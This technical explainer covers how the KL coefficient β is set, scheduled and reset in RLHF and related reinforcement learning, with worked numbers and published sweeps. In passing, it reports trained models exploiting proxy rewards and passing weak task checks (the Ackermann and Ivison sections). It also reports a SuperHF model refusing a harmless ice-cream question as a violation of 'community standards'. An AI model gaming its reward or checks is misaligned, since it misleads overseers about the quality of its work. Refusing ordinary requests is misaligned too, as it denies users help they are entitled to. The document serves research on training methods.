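The idea of adjusting a KL coefficient towards a target is older than RLHF, but the earlier versions limited how much each update changed the policy, rather than how far the policy moved from a reference model. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, which introduced PPO, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) noted that no single β works well across tasks, or even throughout one task. One of their solutions halves β when the KL after an update is less than the target divided by 1.5, and doubles it when the KL is more than 1.5 times the target. They found that the starting value hardly mattered, because β adjusted quickly.

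This KL compares the policy after an update with the policy just before it, so the penalty limits the size of each step and does not depend on the reference model. Its targets were between 0.003 and 0.03 nats per action, but small steps can add up to a large change. If each of 100 updates moves the policy by 0.01 nats, the final policy's KL from the starting policy is about 1 nat when the updates are in unrelated directions and 100 nats when they all point the same way, because KL grows with the square of the distance. A β set by this rule therefore cannot serve as the weight on evidence relative to a prior.

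On seven simulated robotics tasks, the best adaptive KL coefficient scored 0.74, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. The best fixed coefficient scored 0.72, and clipping the ratio of new to old probabilities, a simpler method, scored 0.82. Clipping became the standard form of PPO. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that its gradient is identical to that of a KL penalty whose coefficient varies from sample to sample and switches on abruptly at the clipping boundary. A typical RLHF run with PPO therefore limits KL in two ways, once on each step and once on the distance from the reference model. Only the coefficient on the second is the β of the posterior.

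Robotics researchers also derived the multiplier directly. Relative entropy policy search, from 2010, limits the KL between the new policy's behaviour and the data it learns from, and finds the temperature by minimising a function like β·(log Z + ε) above. Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), from 2018, does the same with the KL from the current policy, then fits a network to the reweighted actions. Soft actor-critic, from the same period, has no reference model. It rewards entropy in the agent's actions, and a later version adjusts the coefficient to hold that entropy at a target. With n possible actions, entropy equals log n minus the KL from the uniform distribution, so the implied prior is uniform.

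Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, apply the idea to a language model that trains on a single hard problem, such as writing faster GPU code. The model makes 64 attempts from each starting solution, and each attempt gets a weight proportional to exp(λr), where λ is the inverse temperature they call β. They found a constant λ hard to choose, because a large value made early training unstable and a small one left almost no signal later, when improvements were tiny. They therefore use bisection to find the λ at which the weights' KL divergence from equal weights is log 2, or 0.69 nats. Keeping the best 32 attempts with equal weights and discarding the rest would give the same divergence, so the rule is about as selective as that.

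Shifting or rescaling the reward has no effect in this scheme, and the weakness of a budget is especially clear. If one attempt scores higher than 63 others that tie, it receives 31% of the weight whether its lead is large or negligible. This matters less here than in RLHF because only the best solution counts, not the average quality of the attempts. If more than half the attempts tie for the best score, no λ reaches the budget.

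| Method | What it holds near a target | KL from |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 6 to 10 nats per response | the model before reinforcement learning |
| Schulman and colleagues | 0.003 to 0.03 nats per action | the policy before each update |
| Relative entropy policy search | a chosen number of nats | the behaviour in the data |
| MPO | a chosen number of nats | the current policy |
| Soft actor-critic | entropy | the uniform distribution, in effect |
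| Zhou, training | 0.15 nats per token | the fine-tuned model |
| Zhou, learning during testing | 0.15 nats per token | a moving average of the model itself |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues | 0.69 nats per starting solution | the current policy |

Among methods that use a KL from a language model, only Ziegler and colleagues' method and Zhou's training stage limit the total distance from a fixed prior. Yuksekgonul and colleagues add that protection through a separate penalty for moving away from the initial model, with a coefficient fixed at 0.1 for most problems and 0.01 for algorithm contests. A fixed coefficient can work across problems with unrelated reward units, from test scores to inverse running times, because the weights it is balanced against no longer depend on those units.

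## What happens if the coefficient or the reference model changes during training?

A controller changes β in response to the measured KL. A developer can also plan the change in advance, usually by starting with a large β and lowering it, which researchers call annealing. Another option is to keep β constant and periodically replace the reference model with a copy of the model in training. In theory, annealing β and replacing the reference model can lead to the same posterior, but they have given different results in experiments.

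### Annealing with a fixed reference

If training converges, only the final β matters, because the optimum depends on the current coefficient and not on earlier ones. The idealised update described earlier shows how much a shorter run remembers. With step size s and a coefficient β_t that varies from step to step, the model's inverse temperature follows

λ_{t+1} = (1 − s·β_t)·λ_t + s.

Each step shrinks the existing λ slightly, so the influence of earlier steps fades, and it fades faster when β is larger. The table shows λ after 1,000 steps at s = 0.01 under several schedules.

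| β in steps 1–500 | β in steps 501–1,000 | Final λ | Target λ for the last β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.02 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 6.0 | unlimited |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | unlimited |

A large β at the end of training removes almost all the effect of earlier training, but a small one leaves the run short of its target. At β = 0, the effects of earlier training never fade. For example, a run that drops its penalty halfway ends four units of λ behind a run that never had one, and the gap stays at four however long training continues.

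*Annealed Importance Sampling* (Neal, 1998) moves samples from an easy distribution to a difficult one through a similar sequence of intermediate distributions. Here the easy distribution would be the reference model, and the intermediate ones would be posteriors for smaller and smaller β. Whenever the inverse temperature rises from λ to λ′, the method multiplies each sample's weight by exp((λ′ − λ)·r). The weights correct for samples that lag behind the current distribution, so the estimates converge to the right values as the number of runs grows. Annealed training has no such weights, and a model that lags at one stage carries the lag into the next.

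Training at a constant β already anneals in this sense. Chopin, Crucinio and Korba (2023), in *A connection between Tempering and Entropic Mirror Descent*, study the update

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t^(1−γ)·(π*)^γ,

where π* is the target and γ is a step size between 0 and 1. They show that its iterates are exactly the intermediate distributions of annealing. The idealised RLHF update has this form with γ = s·β.

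Their analysis also supports the common rule of spacing the stages so that the divergence between neighbouring distributions stays small and constant. For nearby posteriors, the KL is about (λ′ − λ)²·Var_λ(r)/2, where λ = 1/β. If the rewards are Gaussian, the variance is constant, so the rule gives equal steps in 1/β rather than in β. For example, if the rewards have standard deviation 1 and β falls from 1 to 0.1 in steps of 0.1, the KL is 0.006 nats for the first stage and 12.5 nats for the last, from 0.2 to 0.1. If 1/β instead rises in steps of 1, the KL is 0.5 nats at every stage.

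In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) lowered β to zero during training. They trained models to turn questions into database queries, with tools for testing draft queries and inspecting the data. The reference was the frozen initial model, and β was 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and 0 from step 80. Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, scored 2.09 percentage points higher on the BIRD benchmark when trained with this schedule than when trained without any penalty, a difference of about 32 of the 1,534 questions. The lead was 1.96 points when a majority vote over 16 attempts picked the answer.

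The entropy of the model's output started at 0.40 in both runs. Without a penalty, it fell to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy stalled. With the schedule, it fell only to 0.20, and accuracy kept improving past step 100. Kakkar and colleagues estimate that the schedule preserved entropy about twice as long. A 31-billion-parameter model started with less entropy, at 0.17.

Both runs ended with β = 0, where any split of probability among equally good answers is optimal. The split a run ends with depends on its training path, and an early penalty keeps the model closer to the reference model's variety while it learns. But no run kept β at 0.005 throughout, so the experiment supports using an early penalty but does not show that lowering it helped. The value 0.005 is also hard to compare with other recipes, because the reward sums seven components and the code divides that sum by each group's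 standard deviation.

### Moving the reference

Now suppose the developer keeps β constant and makes the trained model the new reference after each round. Each round that reaches its optimum multiplies in another factor of exp(r/β), just as two updates on one reward at β = 1 equalled a single update at β = 0.5. After k rounds,

π_k ∝ π_0·exp(k·r/β).

The inverse temperatures (1/β) of successive rounds add up, even when the coefficient varies. Rounds at β = 1, 0.5 and 0.25 contribute 1, 2 and 4, so together they are equivalent to one round at β = 1/7.

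As with PPO's small steps, the KL logged during training can hide this accumulation. With Gaussian rewards and σ = 1, ten rounds at β = 1, each with a KL of 0.5 nats from that round's reference model, produce a model with a KL of 50 nats from the original.

Without a fixed anchor, β controls the speed of training and not its destination. After k rounds, the mean reward falls short of the highest possible reward by at most

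β·log(1/p)/k,

where p is the original model's probability of giving a best response. This follows because the posterior scores at least as well on the penalised objective as a model that gives only best responses. If p is one in a million and β is 0.1, the shortfall after ten rounds is at most 0.14 reward points. Doubling β and running twice as many rounds gives the same limit.

In *REBEL*, Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) write the coefficient as 1/η and call η the learning rate. They train the next model on pairs of responses so that the change in log-odds between the two responses, divided by η, matches the difference in their rewards. If the fit is perfect, the next model is proportional to π_t·exp(η·r), where π_t is the current model. Optimisation theorists call this update mirror descent.

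According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Moonshot AI's Kimi models use a related method. It fits the log-ratio between the new and the current model to the reward minus a baseline, which implicitly resets the reference. The coefficient in such a recipe sets the length of a step, as it does in PPO's adaptive penalty, so comparing it with the β of a fixed-reference recipe is misleading.

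A developer can also penalise both distances at once. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) does this for conversations. With a single response and in the present notation, its update is

π_{t+1} ∝ π_ref^(s·β)·π_t^(1−s·β)·exp(s·r).

In this form of the idealised update, β weights the penalty for distance from the fixed anchor, and s sets how far the model may move from its latest version. Setting β to zero removes the anchor and leaves mirror descent with a learning rate of s.

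Iterated preference optimisation, which repeats DPO on comparisons of the model's latest responses, raises the same choice of reference model. Xiong and colleagues keep the original model as the reference in every round, while Hoang Tran and colleagues use the model from the previous round. Xiong and colleagues note that this second approach resembles a classic algorithm for maximising reward with no KL penalty.

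### Is the evidence in each round new?

Inverse temperatures add across successive rounds, as they do across successive stages of alignment. Adding them is correct Bayesian updating if each round brings independent evidence, but k rounds with the same reward model count the same evidence k times.

Sampling new responses in each round doesn't solve this problem, because the reward model gives any particular text the same score every time. With the checker from earlier, a pass multiplies the odds that a response is truly correct by 99, and one round at β = 0.22 applies that factor. A second round with the same checker applies it again, for a total of about 9,800, even though the second pass adds no new evidence. The larger factor would be justified if the second round used a different checker whose mistakes were unrelated to the first one's.

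New labels can also be counted more than once. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 comparisons in each of five rounds, and each time retrains the reward model on all the comparisons so far and moves the reference. The first 10,000 comparisons then influence all five updates, while the last 10,000 influence only one. To avoid this, the developer can either move the reference and fit each round's reward only to that round's labels, or keep the reference fixed and pool all the labels.

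Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model for three rounds, each time using the same initial reference and every comparison collected so far. At β = 0.03, the average reward on a set of general prompts rose from −5.61 after the first round to 0.66 after the third. After the third round it was 0.59 at β = 0.1 and 0.50 at β = 0.01, so a tenfold change in the coefficient mattered far less than two more rounds. This sweep does not isolate β, because they also changed the weight of an exploration bonus. Since the reference stayed fixed, inverse temperatures did not add up across rounds and cannot explain the rise in reward. The rise must come from more informative comparisons and from training that got closer to its target.

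Even independent labels don't always justify a stronger update. Ten independent raters who agree on a factual question are much better evidence than one, but on a matter of taste, like the restaurant's new dish, more raters only make the estimate of people's preferences more accurate. If 70% of people prefer one dish to another, ten rounds at β = 1, each with new raters and a moving reference, multiply the policy's odds of choosing the preferred dish over the other by about 4,800, even though the new raters only confirm the 70%.

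For a matter of taste, the Gaussian formula for noisy rewards gives the right total. Suppose each of k rounds uses a new reward model whose error has variance τ² and is independent of the others. The errors partly cancel, and the best total inverse temperature is

(1/β)·σ²/(σ² + τ²/k),

where β is the coefficient the developer would use with the true reward. The total rises with k but never exceeds 1/β. With σ = τ, it is half of 1/β after one round and 80% of it after four. Under a moving reference, the coefficient in each of those four rounds would therefore have to be 5β. Reusing one reward model leaves the error as large as before, so the best total stays at half of 1/β, however many rounds there are.

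### Why resets can beat a smaller coefficient

If we treat the reward as evidence, resetting the reference model while keeping the reward fixed is just a slow way to lower β. The reasons to do it anyway come from how training behaves before it converges.

Huang and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient training can stall with a fixed reference even when the starting model is good. In their example, the starting model gives a best response at least one time in six. During training the average reward rises steadily, but the probability of a best response falls to nearly zero, and the number of steps needed to recover it grows exponentially with the required accuracy. This "coverage collapse" occurs even with exact gradients, and a KL penalty does not prevent it. If the penalty is strong, the model never reaches the required reward. A weak penalty starts to counteract the collapse only after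 it has happened.

On the path of posteriors, the best response always gains probability because its reward is always above the average. Gradient ascent on the network's scores can instead lower its probability, because it changes each response's score in proportion to that response's current probability times the gap between its reward and the average. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5 and current probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, so the average reward is 0.925. The score of the common response rises in proportion to 0.85 × 0.075 = 0.064, but the score of the best response rises in proportion to only 0.05 × 0.575 = 0.029. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the best response is less likely than before, although the average reward is higher.

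A strong penalty for diverging from a recent copy of the model keeps the model close to each round's posterior, and repeatedly resetting the reference lets it move far from the original over many rounds. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples and gradient steps such methods need depends on how often the original model gives a best response. Their proofs cover models that train a final layer on frozen features, so they don't extend directly to training a whole language model.

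Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experimental test in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, replacing the reference model with the current model every 200 steps. As in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, a fixed reward model, here with eight billion parameters, supplied the gold reward, and training used a proxy fitted to its labels. The table gives the share of summaries that scored higher than a reference summary under the gold model, for a version of GRPO and for DPO.

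| Model | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets | DPO, fixed reference | DPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% | 68.0% | 66.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% | 71.6% | 73.4% |

Resets helped three of the four models by 8 to 16 points with GRPO but made little difference with DPO. Ackermann and colleagues tuned β separately for each method, so the coefficients in the comparison differ. For Pythia 1B, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets.

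Resets became popular through ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long training runs on reasoning problems. Its developers wanted to stop the KL penalty from overwhelming the reward. If resets did only that, a smaller β should work as well. In the first of two tests of this idea, Ackermann and colleagues compared a run at a constant β of 0.06 with one that used β = 0.3 and resets. Five rounds at 0.3 add up to the same inverse temperature as one at 0.06. At step 1,200, after five resets, the two runs had similar proxy rewards, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets.

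The second test used the original reference throughout and a coefficient of β/i in iteration i. The ideal optimum in iteration i is then π_0·exp(i·r/β), the same as with resets. This schedule clearly beat a constant β but did not match the resets.

Part of the difference comes from incomplete convergence. As β shrinks, the schedule's target moves away and the run approaches it more slowly. In the idealised update, if each round with resets covers 63% of the distance to its target, five rounds reach an inverse temperature of 3.2/β, while the schedule reaches only 2.7/β in the same number of steps. But this lag alone would put the two models at different points on the same path. Proxy reward rises all along that path, so two models on it with equal proxy rewards would be the same model and have equal gold rewards. In the first test, the models had similar proxy rewards but different gold rewards,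 so at least one of the runs had left the path.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the schedule's weaker results to its use of the original model as the reference. After a reset, the penalty keeps the model near the good region it found in the previous round, whereas a weaker penalty towards the original model does not. More broadly, they argue that a sharp peak in the reward, where a small change in the model greatly reduces the reward, is more likely than a flat one to be an error in the proxy. In a run with Pythia 1B, the size of the gradient jumped after each reset and fell once the reward had levelled off. As it fell, the peak became flatter and the proxy predicted the gold model's preferences on the current responses more accurately, so the next round started with a more reliable reward.

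This account explains why, in runs of 1,500 steps, longer rounds of up to 400 steps gave more gold reward for the same KL, even though they allowed fewer resets and so less accumulated evidence. It could also explain why DPO did not benefit, since DPO has no separate reward model with peaks to exploit. However, the theory behind it assumes a Gaussian distribution over continuous actions, whereas text is discrete.

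The advantage also shrank on a second task, following general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano provided the preferences. With a tuned β, resets won 17.4% of comparisons for a 0.5-billion-parameter model, 27.1% for a 1.5-billion one and 49.2% for a 3-billion one. A fixed reference, also with a tuned β, won 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8%. Penalising the size of the gradient directly, without a KL penalty, did better than both at every size, winning 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%.

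## How do practitioners choose the coefficient?

Most developers choose β by trial and error. They take a value from an earlier recipe, train with a few values around it, and compare the runs on reward, KL divergence from the reference model and samples of text. People or a stronger model then judge the results. Developers can't choose β by reward alone, because the posterior's mean reward rises whenever β falls, and they would keep lowering β until training broke down.

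### The InstructGPT sweep

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. The team trained it with several KL coefficients and had people rate the outputs from 1 to 7. Ratings were poor at 0 and 2 and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. The team used 0.02 for all three model sizes, from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters, with a single six-billion-parameter reward model.

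The team shifted the reward so that human-written demonstrations scored 0 on average, but did not rescale it, so a point of reward still means roughly what it did in the Bradley–Terry fit. At the Bayesian value of β = 1, each comparison counts as one observation. At β = 2 it counts as half an observation, and at β = 0.02 it counts as fifty. People gave the best ratings to models trained with β between 0.01 and 0.02, which is 50 to 100 times smaller than the Bayesian value.

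The actual updates were probably weaker than those coefficients suggest. Each run lasted 256,000 episodes, or 500 batches of 512, and the team made one pass of eight gradient updates over each batch. Stopping a run early leaves the policy where a larger β would have put it, so the best β depends on the length of the run as well as the reward. When the team doubled the length for the 1.3-billion model, its scores on two reading tests, SQuADv2 and DROP, fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

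A larger β also failed to prevent losses in abilities that the raters were not judging. PPO training had cut the smallest model's few-shot score on SQuADv2 from 58.9 to 48.1. The team tried to undo such losses by measuring the KL from the original GPT-3 and raising β as far as 2, a hundred times the default. The losses remained, and the reward dropped sharply at the largest values of β.

In theory, a very large β returns the reference model, so it should also have restored the reference model's scores. A likely reason it did not is that the penalty covered only responses to the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers, and did not directly limit how the model answered a reading test. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates worked much better and brought the SQuADv2 score back to 58.3.

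### A sweep that measured stability

In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) ran a similar sweep for RLHF with PPO on a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, but compared the runs by reward. Each figure below is an average over 400 responses from the end of a run.

| β | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −2.86 | −2.84 | −2.84 | −2.77 | −2.24 | −1.85 | −2.07 | −2.21 | −2.18 | −2.13 |

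The runs with β at 0.1 or below ended no better than the original LLaMA model, which averaged −2.73 on test prompts. The posterior cannot explain this, and Mukobi and colleagues attribute it to unstable training. In their wider searches over settings, the loss exploded in 37% of RLHF runs, and the reward rose in only 15%.

The design of the sweep also favoured the winning value, 0.2. The team took this value from StackLLaMA, an earlier open recipe that lowered β from 0.2 to 0.1 during training, and tuned other settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, with β at 0.2. It then varied β while holding everything else fixed. A run at 0.05 might have done better with a smaller learning rate.

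The best coefficient Mukobi and colleagues found, 0.2, is about ten times InstructGPT's 0.02, and the scale of the reward doesn't explain the gap. They whitened their rewards, shifting them to an average of 0 and dividing by their standard deviation. The raw scores of LLaMA's responses had a standard deviation of 1.43, so 0.2 on whitened rewards corresponds to about 0.29 on the raw scale, which is even further from 0.02. Noise in training may explain part of the difference. Each of their updates used 16 responses, against 64 for InstructGPT. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, and a stronger penalty limits the damage. The two teams also judged their runs differently, one by people's ratings and the other by reward.

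Mukobi and colleagues' own method, SuperHF, helps separate the effects of the target from those of the training algorithm. It drops PPO, samples 16 responses to each prompt, and fine-tunes the model on the highest-reward response with a KL penalty. β = 0 gave the highest reward, as expected from the posterior, but also nearly identical answers to different prompts. When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, the model replied that the conversation violated "our community standards". At β = 0.35, the reward was slightly lower and the answers were almost as varied as the original model's.

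The coefficient in SuperHF has similar values but is not a temperature. SuperHF uses the reward only to pick the winning response, so the reward's scale has no effect. The KL term also averages over the reference model's text instead of the trained model's. If we hold the winning responses fixed, the distribution that minimises the loss is a mixture, with weight 1/(1+β) on the winners and β/(1+β) on the reference model. The default β of 0.23 gives weights of 81% and 19%.

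To check for exploitation of the reward, the team scored responses with a second reward model, trained on the other half of the human comparisons. The two reward models tended to score the same response similarly, so they probably shared many blind spots. GPT-4, a more independent judge, rated outputs for relevance, bias, evasiveness and attempts to game the reward. A wide middle range of coefficients did well by its ratings, while the extremes did not. But in pairwise comparisons among the finished models, GPT-4 preferred one model to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. A developer who picks β by such comparisons may find no clear winner.

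### Published settings side by side

Two of the recipes in the next table use automatic checks instead of a learned reward. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liao, Xie et al., 2025) trained small models to answer questions about distances, sizes and directions in videos. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin et al., 2026) trained agents that complete tasks through a command line. The recipes use different reward scales and count KL differently, so the last column gives the evidence that each coefficient implies for a particular reward gap.

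| Recipe | β | Scale of the reward | How it counts KL | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries | 0.1 | standard deviation 1 | whole response | 10 nats per standard deviation |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 0.03 | standard deviation 1 | whole response | 33 nats per standard deviation |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 0.02 | raters' log-odds, shifted | whole response | about 41 nats for a typical pair |
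| Bai and colleagues | 0.001 | reward model's score | whole response | 1,000 nats per point |
| Mukobi and colleagues, RLHF | 0.2 | standard deviation 1 | whole response | 5 nats per standard deviation |
| DPO, usual range | 0.01 to 0.2 | raters' choices, no separate reward | no explicit KL term | 85 to 4 nats for a 70–30 split |
| Liao and colleagues | 0.0001 | relative error for numerical answers, 1 or 0 for others, divided by the group's standard deviation | estimate from each sampled answer | 10,000 nats per standard deviation |
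| Ivison and colleagues | 0 | checker's score, group average subtracted | no penalty | unlimited |

InstructGPT's reward model correctly predicted the choices of labellers it had not trained on 69.6% of the time. If its probabilities were well calibrated, a typical pair of responses would have odds of about 2.3 to 1, which is a reward gap of 0.83. Dividing this gap by the KL coefficient of 0.02 gives 41 nats, which multiplies the odds between the two responses by about 10^18.

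Mukobi and colleagues' RLHF baseline stays much closer to the raters' odds. Their reward model was well calibrated, so a raw gap of 1.43 points, one standard deviation, means that about 81% of raters prefer the higher-scoring response, or odds of 4.2 to 1. With whitened rewards and β = 0.2, the same gap multiplies the model's odds of producing that response over the other by e^5, or about 150. Three or four independent raters who all agreed would justify an update of that size.

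Nobody seems to have chosen a coefficient in the table by this kind of calculation. Even Mukobi and colleagues, who present RLHF as a Bayesian update and call β a temperature, took their value from StackLLaMA. Their coefficient implies modest evidence because PPO was unstable at smaller values.

These figures describe the target distribution, not the trained model. At Ziegler and colleagues' 33 nats per standard deviation, a Gaussian posterior would be more than 500 nats from the reference model, and a policy that writes short summaries could hardly move that far. To find out how strongly a finished run used the evidence, a developer has to measure the run's KL and its gain in reward.

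### Training without a penalty

In 2025 and 2026, many recipes for reasoning and tool use dropped the KL penalty. DAPO, the GRPO variant that discards groups with identical rewards, was an influential early example. The DAPO paper argued that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so penalizing that movement hinders learning.

The case for dropping the KL penalty is stronger when rewards come from automatic checks, such as a program that runs tests on code, because these don't become unreliable on unfamiliar text as a learned reward model does. Dropping the penalty also removes the need to run the reference model on every response.

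Response length also matters. In theory, a model that passes 10% of the time needs to move only 2.3 nats to pass every time. Real training also changes many token probabilities that have nothing to do with passing, and these changes add up in long responses. The agents of Ivison and colleagues can write up to 65,536 tokens for one task. At that length, a drift of 0.01 nats per token would total 655 nats. If the code sums the KL over tokens, a β of 0.001 turns this into a penalty of 0.66 points, most of the reward for a success.

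Ivison and colleagues tested a small KL penalty but trained their final model without one (β = 0). Their runs often collapsed after about 300 of 500 training steps, with the reward falling suddenly. The penalty made the collapses less severe, but the reward was lower overall than without it. The final nine-billion-parameter model solved 33% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line skills, up from 21% before training.

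A lower training reward does not necessarily mean a worse model, because the checks were imperfect. A language model later audited the project's original 14,601 tasks and judged that 76.4% had checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and that another 10.9% gave away the answer in the starting files. The team then repaired or discarded the faulty tasks. The paper's first version compared training with and without the penalty before these repairs, so some of the extra reward earned without the penalty may have come from passing weak checks. Setting β to zero treats every check result as certain, even though many could be wrong.

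In a recipe without a KL penalty, the stopping point still affects how heavily the reward counts. In the idealised run described earlier, choosing when to stop is the same as choosing the inverse temperature. Ivison and colleagues tested a checkpoint of each model every 100 steps and reported the one that scored highest on an easier version of the benchmark. Selecting a checkpoint this way achieves much of what a sweep over β would, and it needs only one training run.

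### When a tiny penalty prevents collapse

Liao and colleagues found the opposite when they trained models of two and seven billion parameters with GRPO, using groups of 14 answers. Setting β = 0 easily led to collapse, and a β of 0.0001 prevented it. With that setting, the smaller model's score on a test of spatial reasoning rose from 23.3 to 35.4, slightly above GPT-4o's 34.0. They suggest that the nature of spatial questions may explain why they needed the penalty when other teams did not.

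A coefficient of 0.0001 weights the evidence in hardly a different way than zero would. The team scored numerical answers by their relative error and other answers as 1 or 0, and GRPO divided these scores by each group's standard deviation. An answer that scores one standard deviation above another therefore gains 10,000 nats of evidence over it. That is enough to override practically any prior, so the coefficient must have helped in some other way.

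One possibility is that the penalty still acts on the model when all 14 answers in a group earn the same reward and the reward term vanishes. The direction of the KL may also help. GRPO's penalty acts like a KL averaged over the reference model's responses, which grows large when the trained model stops producing text that the reference model often writes, as a collapsing model does. Liao and colleagues did not test either explanation.

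In both experiments, a small penalty made training more stable. Their conclusions differ on whether that stability justifies the penalty's drawbacks, and other differences in the recipes could account for this. Ivison and colleagues used several other safeguards against collapse, including groups of 32 responses, which proved more stable than groups of 8. They also did not divide rewards by the group's standard deviation. Neither experiment tested a range of β values with and without these safeguards.

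### Drift from the sampling policy

The other safeguards limit a different distance. In large training systems, one program generates responses and another computes the updates, often while the first is using an older copy of the model. In Ivison and colleagues' system, that copy could be up to four steps behind. The two programs also round numbers differently, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token even when their weights match. The update rule uses these probabilities to determine how each response should change the model.

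Small errors add up over long responses. If the two programs' log-probabilities differ by 0.001 per token, always in the same direction, they differ by 20 nats after 20,000 tokens, which means the probabilities of the whole response differ by a factor of almost 500 million. In their early experiments, Ivison and colleagues saw more instability when a task took more than about ten turns, and none in pilot runs with fewer than five.

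They addressed the source of the problem by computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, which greatly reduced the largest mismatches. They also replaced GRPO with a variant called DPPO, which ignores tokens whose probabilities have drifted too far between sampling and training. DPPO groups all tokens other than the sampled one together, so it measures drift as the change in the sampled token's probability, and the limit was 0.1. A token that goes from 0.50 to 0.62 exceeds this limit, but one that goes from 0.001 to 0.01 does not, even though it became ten times as likely and PPO's usual clipping would have restrained it. Runs with DPPO collapsed less than runs with GRPO.

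A limit of this kind stabilises training, as a KL penalty did in Mukobi and colleagues' sweep, but it does not hold the model near its starting point. Like PPO's limit on each update, it therefore does not act as a prior. A developer who wants to preserve the reference model's variety, tone or caution needs something else, such as a penalty, early stopping or a second reward.

### Changing β after training

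Sweeping β takes a lot of compute because each value needs its own training run. A developer can approximate the results of other values from a single run by combining the trained model with the reference model during text generation. Tianlin Liu and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 as decoding-time realignment.

Like Lee and colleagues' method for DPO, it relies on the log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model, which at the optimum is r/β minus a constant for the prompt. Multiplying the log-ratio by β/β′ gives r/β′ minus another constant, which is the log-ratio for the coefficient β′. With α = β/β′,

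π_new(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1−α)·π(y|x)^α.

Setting α = 0 gives the reference model, and α = 1 gives the trained model. Values between 0 and 1 approximate the effect of a larger β, and values above 1 approximate that of a smaller one. In the three-response example, the posterior at β = 1 is 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. To apply α = 2, we square these probabilities, divide by the reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and rescale. This gives 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, which is the posterior at β = 0.5. The calculation doesn't require knowing the reward or its scale.

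Rescaling over all possible responses is infeasible for real text, so practitioners apply the formula to each next token. They add (1−α) times the reference model's scores to α times the trained model's scores, then convert the result to probabilities. This is an approximation, because the exact probability of an opening word depends on everything that could follow it.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to begin a response in two ways. The safe opening always leads to a reward of 1.2, and the risky one is equally likely to lead to a reward of 2 or 0. The posterior chooses the risky opening 56% of the time at β = 1 and should choose it 72% of the time at β = 0.5, because a stronger update also makes the good ending more likely. Combining the models token by token at α = 2 to imitate β = 0.5 gives only 61%. The trained model's first-token probabilities reflect the endings it would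 generate itself, and a model trained at β = 0.5 would generate better ones on average. When imitating a smaller β, the method therefore gives too little weight to openings whose endings vary a lot in reward.

The formula also assumes that training converged. In the earlier idealised run of 1,000 steps with a step size of 0.01, a model trained at β = 0.01 reached an inverse temperature of only 9.5, instead of 100. Setting α = 2 would double this to 19. Retraining for 1,000 steps at β = 0.005, the coefficient that α = 2 is supposed to imitate, would give 9.8. A developer who found that α = 2 produced the best answers and then retrained with half the coefficient would therefore get almost the original model again. Training for more steps, or with a larger step size, would bring the retrained model closer to the α = 2 model.

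Raising α above 1 also magnifies every other change from training, including drift unrelated to the reward. Values between 0 and 1 are safer because they stay between two models the developer can test directly. Generating text this way requires two model evaluations per token, so a developer might use it to compare several strengths on one set of prompts and then train a single model to match the best.
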